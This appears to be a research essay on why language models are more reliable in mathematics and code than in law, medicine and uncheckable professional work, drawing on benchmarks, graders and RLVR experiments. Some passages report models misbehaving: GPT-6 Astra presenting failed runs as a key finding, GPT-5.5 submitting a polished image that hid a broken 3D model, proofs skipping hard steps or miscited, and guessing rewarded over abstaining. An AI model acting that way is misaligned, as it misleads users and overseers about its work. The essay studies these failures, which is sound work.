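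Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. The best strategy is therefore to answer every question, however uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate in large part because developers choose models that do well on popular tests, and these tests penalize honesty about uncertainty.

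The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a chance p of being right then gains p − (1 − p)c on average by answering, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience's index, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model needs to be more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the most influential tests to change their scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because the popular tests would still reward guesses.

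Evidence from Tu and colleagues mostly suggests that models respond to the incentive, or do something like it. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave no answer 2,492 times, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning gave no answer only 63 times. Yet both versions were right on about 17% of the questions they both attempted, so the training made the model more likely to answer without making it more knowledgeable.

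However, reinforcement learning may not be the cause, because another version that had learned only from examples of a reasoning model's answers left just 76 questions unanswered. Answering more questions also doesn't always bring worse judgement. DeepSeek-R1 skipped 81 questions and DeepSeek-V3 skipped 480, but R1 was more accurate on shared questions (35% against 27.5%) and its confidence was better calibrated.

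Guessing barely raises accuracy on obscure facts, since few of the guesses are right, but a plain accuracy score doesn't show how many wrong answers users will see. This matters more in law or medicine, where a person has to notice a bad guess, than in mathematics and software, where a proof checker or a good test suite can reject it.

### Language models as graders

Open-ended answers need a grader, which is often another language model. If it accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model that is right with probability p will score

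p × s + (1 − p) × f.

The judges in Iyengar's study accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. With these judges, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 89% and one that is right 60% of the time would score 76%, so a true gap of 30 points would shrink to 13. Lenient grading therefore helps weak models most, and makes domains where models often fail look much more like domains where they succeed.

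Those judges were marking mathematics, where right and wrong are clear. In law, even people disagree about whether an answer is right. In Magesh and colleagues' study, a second person grading the responses agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. A language model grading legal answers can't be expected to agree with experts much more often than they agree with each other.

A high rate of agreement with experts may not show that a grader catches mistakes. If experts approve of 90% of the answers, a grader that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. To compare domains, we need to know how often the grader rejects an answer that experts reject. Calibrating graders against bar examiners, as the Thai legal test did, helps to get the average score right, but a grader can have the right average and still accept many bad answers if it rejects enough good ones.

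Graders can also be unstable. Yin and colleagues' conversation scores, for example, fell sharply with a different judge. Tu and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of options, the position of an instruction or the random seed shifted scores by as much as the improvements developers report. They recommend marking the same answers with several versions of the grading prompt and publishing the spread in scores.

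### Tasks that never become test questions

Most tests include only questions with short, checkable answers. Phan and colleagues, for example, required such answers and excluded open-ended questions. This requirement leaves out little of contest mathematics but much of law and medicine, such as advising a client whether to settle or deciding how much treatment a frail patient can bear.

If models are worse at the tasks that tests leave out, the tests exaggerate the models' ability in these domains. Suppose 30% of legal work is questions with short answers, and a model gets 90% of these right but only 60% of the rest. It would score 90% on a test of short answers but succeed at 69% of the work overall. Nobody knows the true figures, because measuring them would require grading the answers that are hard to check.

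Mathematics tests also miss some errors because they usually mark only the final number, and Wen and colleagues found that models often reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. But when the reasoning matters, mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, while lawyers have no equivalent tool.

### What remains after correction

No single correction applies to every gap. Cleaning the questions removed almost four fifths of the difference between school mathematics and reading comprehension, but other gaps are much too large for faulty questions to explain. For example, more than half of the Saudi answers in the key would have to be wrong for key errors alone to produce the difference between the GDPR and Saudi data protection law.

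The gap between reasoning and knowledge on HLE-Diamond is harder to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20 points lower on knowledge. If it were equally good at both, the answer key would have to be wrong on about a quarter of the knowledge questions and none of the reasoning questions. The original exam did contain errors on that scale, but HLE-Diamond is a refined version, so most of the gap probably reflects a real difference in ability.

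Contamination inflates some results in mathematics and code, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train on them. It can't explain success on problems that had no known solution to memorize, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before November 2026.

The true gap between mathematics and other domains is probably smaller than published scores suggest for questions with short answers, because correcting answer keys raises scores in subjects like biology and reading comprehension, while removing contaminated questions lowers them in mathematics and code. The gap is probably larger than published scores suggest for professional work as a whole, because multiple choice, partial credit and lenient graders all raise scores in law and medicine, and the tests omit much of the work that requires judgement.

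## Cases where the explanations predict different things

The web is full of code in mainstream languages such as Python, test suites can check it, AI developers train models heavily on it, and companies pay for the result. A model's success at writing Python therefore fits almost every explanation and doesn't favour any of them.

Suppose a model scores 90% in Python and 30% on a little-known statute. Text, checkers, training and demand are all plentiful for Python and scarce for the statute. The difference in text might cause the whole 60-point gap, or each of the four differences might cause 15 points of it. The scores fit both explanations. Testing the model on Java and another obscure statute wouldn't help, because all four factors would differ together again. To separate their effects, we need cases where one factor is present and another is missing.

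### Programming languages that few people use

People invent esoteric programming languages mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A computer can run and test these programs as easily as Python programs, but there is little text about the languages and no commercial reason to train on them. Models should therefore succeed here if they do well at whatever a program can check, but fail if their reliability depends on redundancy in the training text.

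In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Evaluation artifacts can't explain much of this gap, because the problems and tests were the same.

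The result is weaker evidence for redundancy than it looks, because esoteric languages are also hard by design. GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, labels far more projects as Python (about 685,000) than as Brainfuck (2,028), but the number of projects doesn't predict which esoteric languages are hardest for models. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace (86 compared with 125), yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

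A later test used the same problems in four of the languages. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let agents run code as often as they liked and keep files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems. The table combines its Brainfuck results from both studies:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
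|---|---|
| Read the documentation | 2.5% |
| Run and revise its program up to five times | 6% |
| Run code without limit, but write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Run code without limit and write Python that generates Brainfuck | 99% |

The studies differed in other ways, so the increase from 6% to 36% is only a rough measure of how much extra runs help. The last two rows are more comparable because they come from the same study.

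Python helps because a Python program can name the memory cells and then print the Brainfuck code, so the programmer doesn't have to remember which cell holds which value. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4. Running code let the agent test this approach, but it also depended on a language the model already knew well.

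Weaker models gained little from feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 5% of the Brainfuck problems with unlimited runs. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11% across the four languages, although its published score on SWE-bench Verified was within two points of GPT-5.4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when Sharma and colleagues told it in words how to use a generator, but it solved 64 with ready-made helper code.

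### Adding a checker without adding text

Esoteric languages lack both text and training, so failure in them can't show which of the two matters more. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) supplied the training without adding more text. They used RLVR to train a separate copy of Qwen3 4B, a small model, for each of five less common languages on about 5,400 contest problems. People use these languages for real work, but little public code is written in them. The largest public collection has about 200 gigabytes of Python and 2 gigabytes of Julia and Fortran.

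| Language | Problems solved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| Lua | 11% | 23% |

Redundancy alone predicts no improvement, since the model had read no new code by other people. The training prompts for Fortran and OCaml did include some advice on common mistakes, but the researchers removed it for the test. When they instead trained the same model on 1,987 Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose to only 3%. Sonnet 4 itself scored 12%, which was lower than the small model's score after training with a checker.

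Pretraining still mattered, because it determined whether training with the checker could begin. Before that training, Qwen3 4B wrote a working Fortran program on 0.09% of tries. Training used groups of 32 tries, so if every problem were equally hard, only about 3% of groups would contain a success to reward. Qwen3 4B still improved, but two smaller models did not improve on the same problems.

### Software versions and options

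Software work includes both writing programs, which is mostly reasoning, and remembering what an option is called or which release changed a default setting, which is pure recall. Comparing models' performance on these tasks can show whether they are reliable at software in general or only at certain kinds of software task.

The redundancy explanation predicts good answers about popular tools and poor ones about obscure tools. The conflicting-text explanation predicts mistakes after a setting changes, because the older tutorials all describe the old setting. Training with a checker should help only with details that the training tasks use. The executable-feedback explanation predicts that a model will be much more reliable when it can run the tool or open its help page than when it answers from memory.

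There is little direct evidence. AA-Omniscience includes software recall, but its published chart can't show whether software is easier than law. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, says he no longer memorizes whether a library calls an argument "dim" or "axis", because agents recall such details well. His examples, PyTorch and NumPy, are among the most widely used libraries in the field, so the redundancy explanation also predicts that agents would recall these details well.

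The OCaml experiment gives some evidence about less popular software. Qwen3 4B misused built-in functions in 60% of its OCaml programs before training and in 32% afterwards, according to Claude Sonnet 4's labels. The compiler rejects invented functions, so training makes the model less likely to invent them. The model may have recalled more of the real functions, or it may have learned to avoid the ones it didn't know. Neither would help it remember which release removed an option, unless a training problem depended on that.

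### Research proofs without a proof checker

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems they have solved but not published. The systems write their proofs in ordinary language, and experts referee them. A strict reading of the redundancy explanation predicts failure because the exact proofs can't be in the training text. A strict reading of the checkability thesis also predicts failure because no program can reliably check the answers. The explanations based on clean text and heavy training on mathematics predict success.

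In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten math problems in late May 2026. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. At least two experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five problems right. ProofCouncil, which uses ChatGPT but can also consult other companies' models, got six or seven.

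The organizers had tried candidate problems on other leading models, which solved none of the ten, so this was a hard selection.

Systems tended to do best when the literature contained similar results. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a related problem. Redundancy can therefore help with new problems by supplying a method. But it doesn't explain every success, because one system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees.

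The referees often saw solutions that covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, or that cited papers for results they didn't contain. Training that rewards only a correct final answer could cause the skipped steps, and so could imitation of published papers, which also leave steps to "standard arguments". The proof checker Lean would reject such a gap whatever its cause.

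Results had improved by October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. But the problems and scoring had changed, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling the batches. A wrong proof could now lose marks, while a blank answer scored zero. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, and three were correct.

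GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models fail wherever their answers can't be checked automatically. Practice on checkable mathematics may have helped with these proofs, though the scores can't confirm it. Without an automatic checker, someone still has to work out which proofs are correct.

Referees can't fully replace Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what they are least able to guarantee for long proofs. It also points out that Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a complete human-readable version. Some of the difference in reliability between the two kinds of proof may therefore come from the grading. First Proof can't measure how much, because it didn't test the same theorems in both forms.

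### Which kinds of mathematics models do well

Language models' reliability also varies within mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He observed that nearly all of the most famous results by language models were examples or counterexamples, such as an object that disproves a conjecture.

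Checkability is an obvious explanation for the differences in reliability. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, notes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, was hard to find but quick to check. Gowers doubts that the form of the statement is what matters. People proving a theorem also have to search for something, such as an intermediate statement that makes the proof work. Examples aren't always easy to check, since showing that an object has the required property can take a long proof.

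He suggests that models also benefit from knowing many standard techniques and from working fast enough to make many failed attempts. These advantages suit problems that a fairly ordinary idea can solve once somebody tries it. Experts often said that a specialist with a small hint could have found the new solutions.

Models seem weaker at judging which approaches are worth pursuing. Suppose every step of a proof offers ten plausible moves. A five-step proof then has 100,000 possible routes, which a computer can search, but a 15-step proof has a million billion. Someone who can rule out all but two moves at each step of the 15-step proof has only 32,768 routes to try.

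Gowers thinks the training text may be partly responsible, because published proofs leave out the dead ends. Mathematicians don't read about many dead ends either, but they learn by doing research. RLVR also involves practice, but a reward for the final answer doesn't penalize wasted effort. Gowers suggests adding a penalty for exploring too many dead ends.

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since weakened the pattern he noticed, because it was a proof rather than a counterexample. It is weaker evidence about judgement, since months of expert guidance may have supplied much of the pruning.

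### Simple visual tasks

Models can be unreliable at a task even when their answers are easy to check. Counting the mugs in a picture has one right answer, and a program can compare a model's count with the key. Yet perception errors account for most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

Lack of practice could explain this. The leading models sometimes succeed on these questions, so RLVR would have successes to reward. Lack of text could also explain it, because people seldom write down which mugs in a photograph have no steam. A third possible cause is the way models process images. The choice of questions also exaggerates the weakness.

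ARC-AGI-3 provides related evidence. It is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A program scores the games, and they respond to every action, so models have both a checker and feedback. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do much better. The analysis found that the two models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule, and that they mistook the games for others they knew from training. Like Haiku with its Brainfuck interpreter, they had feedback but used it poorly.

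### What laboratories choose to train on

In a 2025 essay, Karpathy treated checkability as the main reason for uneven progress. In April 2026 he added a second condition, describing the pattern as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care".

Karpathy's main example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Chess was equally checkable for both models, so checkability can't explain the improvement. Karpathy attributes it to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to include in pretraining. He offers this as his understanding and gives no source, and some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being a better model overall.

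If he is right, the example also supports the redundancy explanation, because more chess in the training data made the model better at chess. A laboratory's attention affects reliability through the other causes, since developers can add text, write answer keys or build checkers. They tend to do so where they expect to make money. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* counts more than 35 companies that sell practice environments to laboratories. Some of them copy the interfaces of sites like DoorDash so that agents can practise using them.

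Developers' attention still matters as an explanation because it suggests how soon a weakness could disappear. A laboratory could quickly generate a million pictures of mugs with known counts. It can't produce decades of commentary on a national statute, though it could train more on the commentary that exists.

The summary of Karpathy's talk expresses the idea as a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value.

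A language model wrote this summary, and Karpathy read it before publishing. The formula is useful as a checklist but not as a measurement. Two of its factors overlap, since laboratories focus most on what has economic value. Multiplying the factors also implies that ability is close to zero if any factor is. GPT-5.4 is a counterexample because, by writing Python, it mastered languages with almost no economic value.

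Karpathy also describes a weakness within software. Agents wrote code for him that worked but was bloated, and they couldn't simplify a small program for training language models, however he prompted them. Tests reward working code whether or not it is simple. This fits the checkability thesis, since text and demand are plentiful for both working code and simple code, but it is one programmer's experience.

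### Predictions and results

The table compares what each explanation predicts on its own. A dash means no clear prediction.

| Case | Redundancy | Clean text | Checkability | Executable feedback | Laboratory attention | Evaluation artifacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esoteric languages, at most five rounds of feedback | Fail | – | Succeed | Little help | Fail | No gap with Python | 0 to 11%, compared with 100% in Python |
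| Esoteric languages, unlimited runs | Fail | – | Succeed | Succeed | Fail | No gap with Python | 11 to 99.7%, depending on the agent |
| Less common languages, after RLVR | No change | No change | Improve | No change | Improve | No change | Improved to 7 to 23% |
| Software options, from memory | Succeed for popular tools | Fail after changes | – | No help | Succeed for popular tools | – | Little direct evidence |
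| Research proofs in ordinary language | Succeed near known results | Succeed | Fail | Worse than in Lean | Succeed | – | Seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra |
| Simple visual tasks | Fail | – | Succeed | – | Fail | Scores too low | Best models wrong on 2 to 4% of tries |

Redundancy in the training text best explains how reliably models recall statutes and birthdays, and probably software options too. Conflicting text makes recall less reliable when a fact has changed. In programming and mathematics, redundant text gives the model enough ability to succeed occasionally, and training with a checker makes success more frequent. Feedback from running code matters most on unfamiliar or difficult work, if the model is strong enough to use it.

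Comparing real programming languages only partly separates the effects of text and checkers, because the languages differ in difficulty as well as popularity. Researchers could separate them better by inventing a language that is Python with its commands renamed, so that it is no harder than Python but has no existing text. They could then pretrain copies of a model on different amounts of text in the new language and give half the copies RLVR on the same problems. If training with checkers can make up for a lack of text, the copies given RLVR should all reach a similar level. If its benefit depends on text, RLVR should help more when a copy was pretrained on more text.

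Researchers could test whether models recall software details better than law only because the software details are repeated more often in training text. They could choose software options and sections of law that appear equally often in an open model's training text, then ask the model about both without tools. If repetition alone explains the gap in accuracy, the gap should disappear.

Models may struggle with simple visual tasks such as counting because they lack practice or because they have trouble perceiving the image. To test this, a program could draw thousands of scenes and record the number of objects in each. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the pictures with RLVR and another on the same pictures with written descriptions, then test both on real photographs. A large improvement in only the RLVR copy would suggest that the model lacked practice, while a similar improvement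 in both would suggest that its original training data lacked descriptions. If neither copy improved, the way the model processes images would be the likelier cause.

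## What to expect where no automatic checker exists

The experiments proposed above all need an answer key, and much professional work has none. No program can decide whether a client should settle, whether a frail patient should have surgery, whether a city should cap rents or why a government fell. The difficulty isn't the same in every case:

- Some answers are costly to check. A lawyer can confirm that no later decision overruled a memo's main case, but the search might take a day.
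- Some answers are slow to check. A forecast of what a rent cap will do to the housing supply may take ten years to test, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap.
- Some answers have no agreed standard. Two historians who have read the same archives can still disagree about why a government fell.

A single piece of work can combine all these difficulties. A policy paper on rent caps might report current rents, predict the effect on supply, and recommend a trade-off between tenants' and landlords' interests.

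Developers can largely solve the problem of cost by paying experts to write answer keys. Money helps less when the right answer takes a long time to become known. Developers can train on old cases whose outcomes are known, but the model may have read about those outcomes in pretraining. If experts disagree even when they have all the evidence, money can't produce an answer key, and training can only reward what the chosen raters prefer. Readers can still check the quotations and dates in a disputed interpretation, and whether it ignores important evidence.

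### What each explanation predicts

| Cause | Errors to expect | Most common when | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little repetition in the training text | Wrong names, dates, section numbers or doses | Few documents state the fact | By looking up the source |
| Outdated or conflicting text | A real rule or guideline from the wrong year or place | The rule changed recently or varies by place | By comparing it with a dated official text |
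| Little training with a checker | Answers that change between tries, or skip the hardest step | The reasoning differs from anything a program can mark | By asking several times, or asking an expert |
| No feedback during the work | Early mistakes that survive into the final draft | The work has many dependent steps | By reviewing every step |
| Weak tests | More errors than the published score suggests | Graders are lenient, or tests leave out judgement | By grading a sample of real work |

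These are predictions about where errors will be most common. None of the explanations gives an absolute error rate for legal advice or clinical judgement.

The lack of feedback matters more as work gets longer. Suppose a legal memo makes 20 factual claims and a model has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The memo then has a 67% chance of containing no mistakes. If a checker caught nine in ten mistakes and the model corrected them, that chance would rise to 96%.

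In history, a model should know the French Revolution much better than the politics of one provincial town, because its training text repeats facts about the Revolution far more often. If asked why a government fell, it will probably tend to repeat the account that most texts give. That account may be good history, but a reader who doesn't know the field won't learn that there are others.

### Work that people graded

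Some of the best evidence comes from tests in which people judge finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared each agent's files with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

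In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. As the executable-feedback explanation predicts, agents often failed to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking required inspecting a building design or playing a game.

The rate then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model.

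Better models account for only part of this increase. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each deliverable. By July 2026, they could work for up to 24 hours with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The center says this improved the results but doesn't report by how much.

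The index also covers only part of the work that no program can check. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators couldn't judge on the spot and projects that required talking to a client. They also left out most legal work because it contained personal information, and content writing because models could already do much of it. The results are therefore most informative about work that takes a lot of effort to check, and provide almost no evidence about clinical decisions or policy forecasts.

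Evaluators in 2025 agreed with each other 94% of the time, the same rate expected of two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables. Evaluations took 11 minutes on average, long enough to spot an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, but possibly too short to find a subtle mistake in a polished data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer as the agents' work improved.

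Epoch AI tested models on its own research work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. That still counts as failure, because an employee's work has to meet all of them. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

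Failures can be hard to notice where no automatic checker exists. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its code had run, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed the finding.

According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% in the November round, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Models still tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes their self-review unreliable.

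Models do much better on shorter assignments. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, as evidence that models already nearly matched humans in 2025 at kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. A legal client rarely supplies a complete brief, and working out which facts matter is a large part of the lawyer's job.

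### Whether uncheckable work improves more slowly

If Wei's thesis is right, AI will improve more slowly at tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test, because they cover the same two models on work graded by people and on work graded mostly by programs. Since the starting scores differ, the last column compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p).

| Test | Who or what grades it | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Odds of success multiplied by |
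|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Test suite | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tests and a language model with a rubric | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |

Human-graded work improved at least as fast as the rest. This compares only two models, and the tests differ in difficulty, so the order of the three isn't reliable. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models barely improve without an automatic checker.

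A weaker version of the thesis could still be true. Many freelance projects have parts that a program can check, such as whether a file opens or a web page loads, and training on checkable tasks may have taught models to handle those parts. Developers can also pay people to grade similar projects. The index excludes work that is slow to check, so models could still be improving slowly on that work.

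Broader evidence also counts against a sharp divide. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labour market. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks rather than jumping suddenly on a few. If training with checkers improved performance only on tasks that programs can mark, progress should have been much more concentrated. But they chose tasks that language models could plausibly help with, so the result doesn't cover whole jobs.

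Task length was a poor guide to difficulty in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So the rule that models are less reliable on longer tasks, because errors compound, applies to tasks of a similar kind but not across very different ones.

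### Substitutes for a checker

When developers can't write a program that recognizes a right answer, they can reward something that usually accompanies one. The obvious choice is another language model's approval, but this can become less informative as models improve.

The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for freelance projects. The judge could open both deliverables in real applications and inspect them. Its makers set its strictness so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the evaluators', at about 3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

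| Model | Evaluators accepted | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every good deliverable by GPT-5.5, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. It can't have accepted much more than 3% of the earlier models' bad deliverables. At most 35% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables it accepted were good enough for people, so a developer who used this judge as a reward would reinforce bad work about twice as often as good work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether a client can rely on a deliverable.

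#### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller ones. For a question about eviction, a lawyer might assign five points to stating the correct notice period, three to mentioning an exemption, and minus five to advising the tenant to leave at once. A language model then marks each item, and the total is the answer's score. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria in this way to test models, and developers can use the same kind of score as a reward in training.

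Rubric grading suits answers that take a lot of work to check, because an expert writes the rubric once and the grading model can apply it thousands of times. It helps much less if the expert doesn't know the outcome, or if another expert would have written different criteria. A rubric also misses any fault its writer didn't anticipate. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

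Anthropic's figures for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, show a similar mismatch. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the rubric, 61.5% and 61.2%, but their Elo ratings, which come from comparing two answers directly, were 1669 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 68% of comparisons between the two. Its higher rating may reflect real quality that the rubric missed, or only a more appealing style.

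#### The likelihood of a reference answer

A second language model isn't necessary if an expert has already written a good answer. The model being trained writes its reasoning, and software calculates how probable the expert's answer is as the next piece of text. Reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable earns a higher reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this idea on two models with 3 billion parameters.

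The best version used the logarithm of the probability:

R = log P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

Using the logarithm of an answer's probability matters when the answer is long. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.7 in a billion. Raising each token's probability to 91% increases this to about 6 in a billion, which is still too small to affect training. But the logarithm rises from −21.1 to −18.9, a difference large enough to learn from.

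On competition mathematics, the likelihood reward worked about as well as a checker when the model always chose its most probable next token. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 56.8% of problems after training with the likelihood reward and 55.9% after training with right-or-wrong rewards. But when the model chose tokens with ordinary randomness, it solved 44.2% after training with the likelihood reward, compared with 55.4% after training with right-or-wrong rewards. The likelihood reward had made the model less consistent, which is a serious drawback where reliability is the goal.

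On mathematical proofs and general requests with long answers, the models almost stopped reasoning and predicted the reference answers no better than models trained to copy such answers without reasoning. On proofs, Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning fell from an average of 474 tokens to nine, including formatting. Attempts to keep the reasoning longer didn't improve the results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a related method did beat copying in earlier work, after about ten times as much training.

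Even if the method worked better, a high likelihood wouldn't necessarily mean a good answer. Two lawyers can give the same advice in very different words, and this reward favours the reference's wording.

#### Counting words in a text corpus

For factual questions, developers can check a model's statements against a large body of text without asking another model to judge them. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CorVer, in which a small program extracts the subject and object from each sentence, such as "Dante" and "Florence", and counts how often the two occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 if they do one to four times, 0 for five to 19 times, and +0.1 for 20 or more. The model gets a separate reward if its final answer matches an answer key.

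The counts do help predict whether a sentence is correct. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

Training with the counts also made answers more accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 58% to 66%. It reached only 60% when the researchers left out the word counts and kept the other rewards. All six models they tested improved on all five sets of questions, without access to Wikipedia during the test. The gain was only 1.7 points on SimpleQA, where the same Llama model still answered 4% of questions correctly. In another test, the average gain was 12 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7 points for the least popular quarter.

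The method has weaknesses for law. It discards the relation between subject and object, so "the court upheld the eviction ban" and "the court struck down the eviction ban" would get the same reward. It also penalizes true statements that few people have written down, including much of the law in a small country. If a rule has just changed, the old version will usually have the higher count. CorVer also needs an answer key, so it mostly supplements a checker rather than replacing it.

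None of these experiments tested legal advice or clinical judgement. Yin and colleagues found that their model improved at mathematics after they trained it on chat using a reward model, so imperfect rewards could plausibly bring out existing abilities in law and medicine too. But such rewards can't supply facts the model never learned, such as the contents of a statute.

### Wrong answers that look right

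Training that rewards approval favours correct answers only if the people or models judging them can recognize that they are correct. One of the freelance projects asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased with it.

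A model's written explanation may not help readers judge whether its answer is correct. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight with it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference was four judgements out of 152, so the study doesn't show that explanations do harm. But it gives no sign that they helped, even in a subject where readers can check each step.

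Zhu and colleagues cite similar results from several earlier experiments, dating back to 2021, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. In one from 2025, explanations raised people's confidence in incorrect answers even when the explanations added no useful information.

To test more models, the researchers used language models as judges. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly without seeing the reasoning. Their measure is the judge's average accuracy across these groups once it has seen the reasoning:

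v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

A judge that accepts everything scores only 50%, however accurate the model is.

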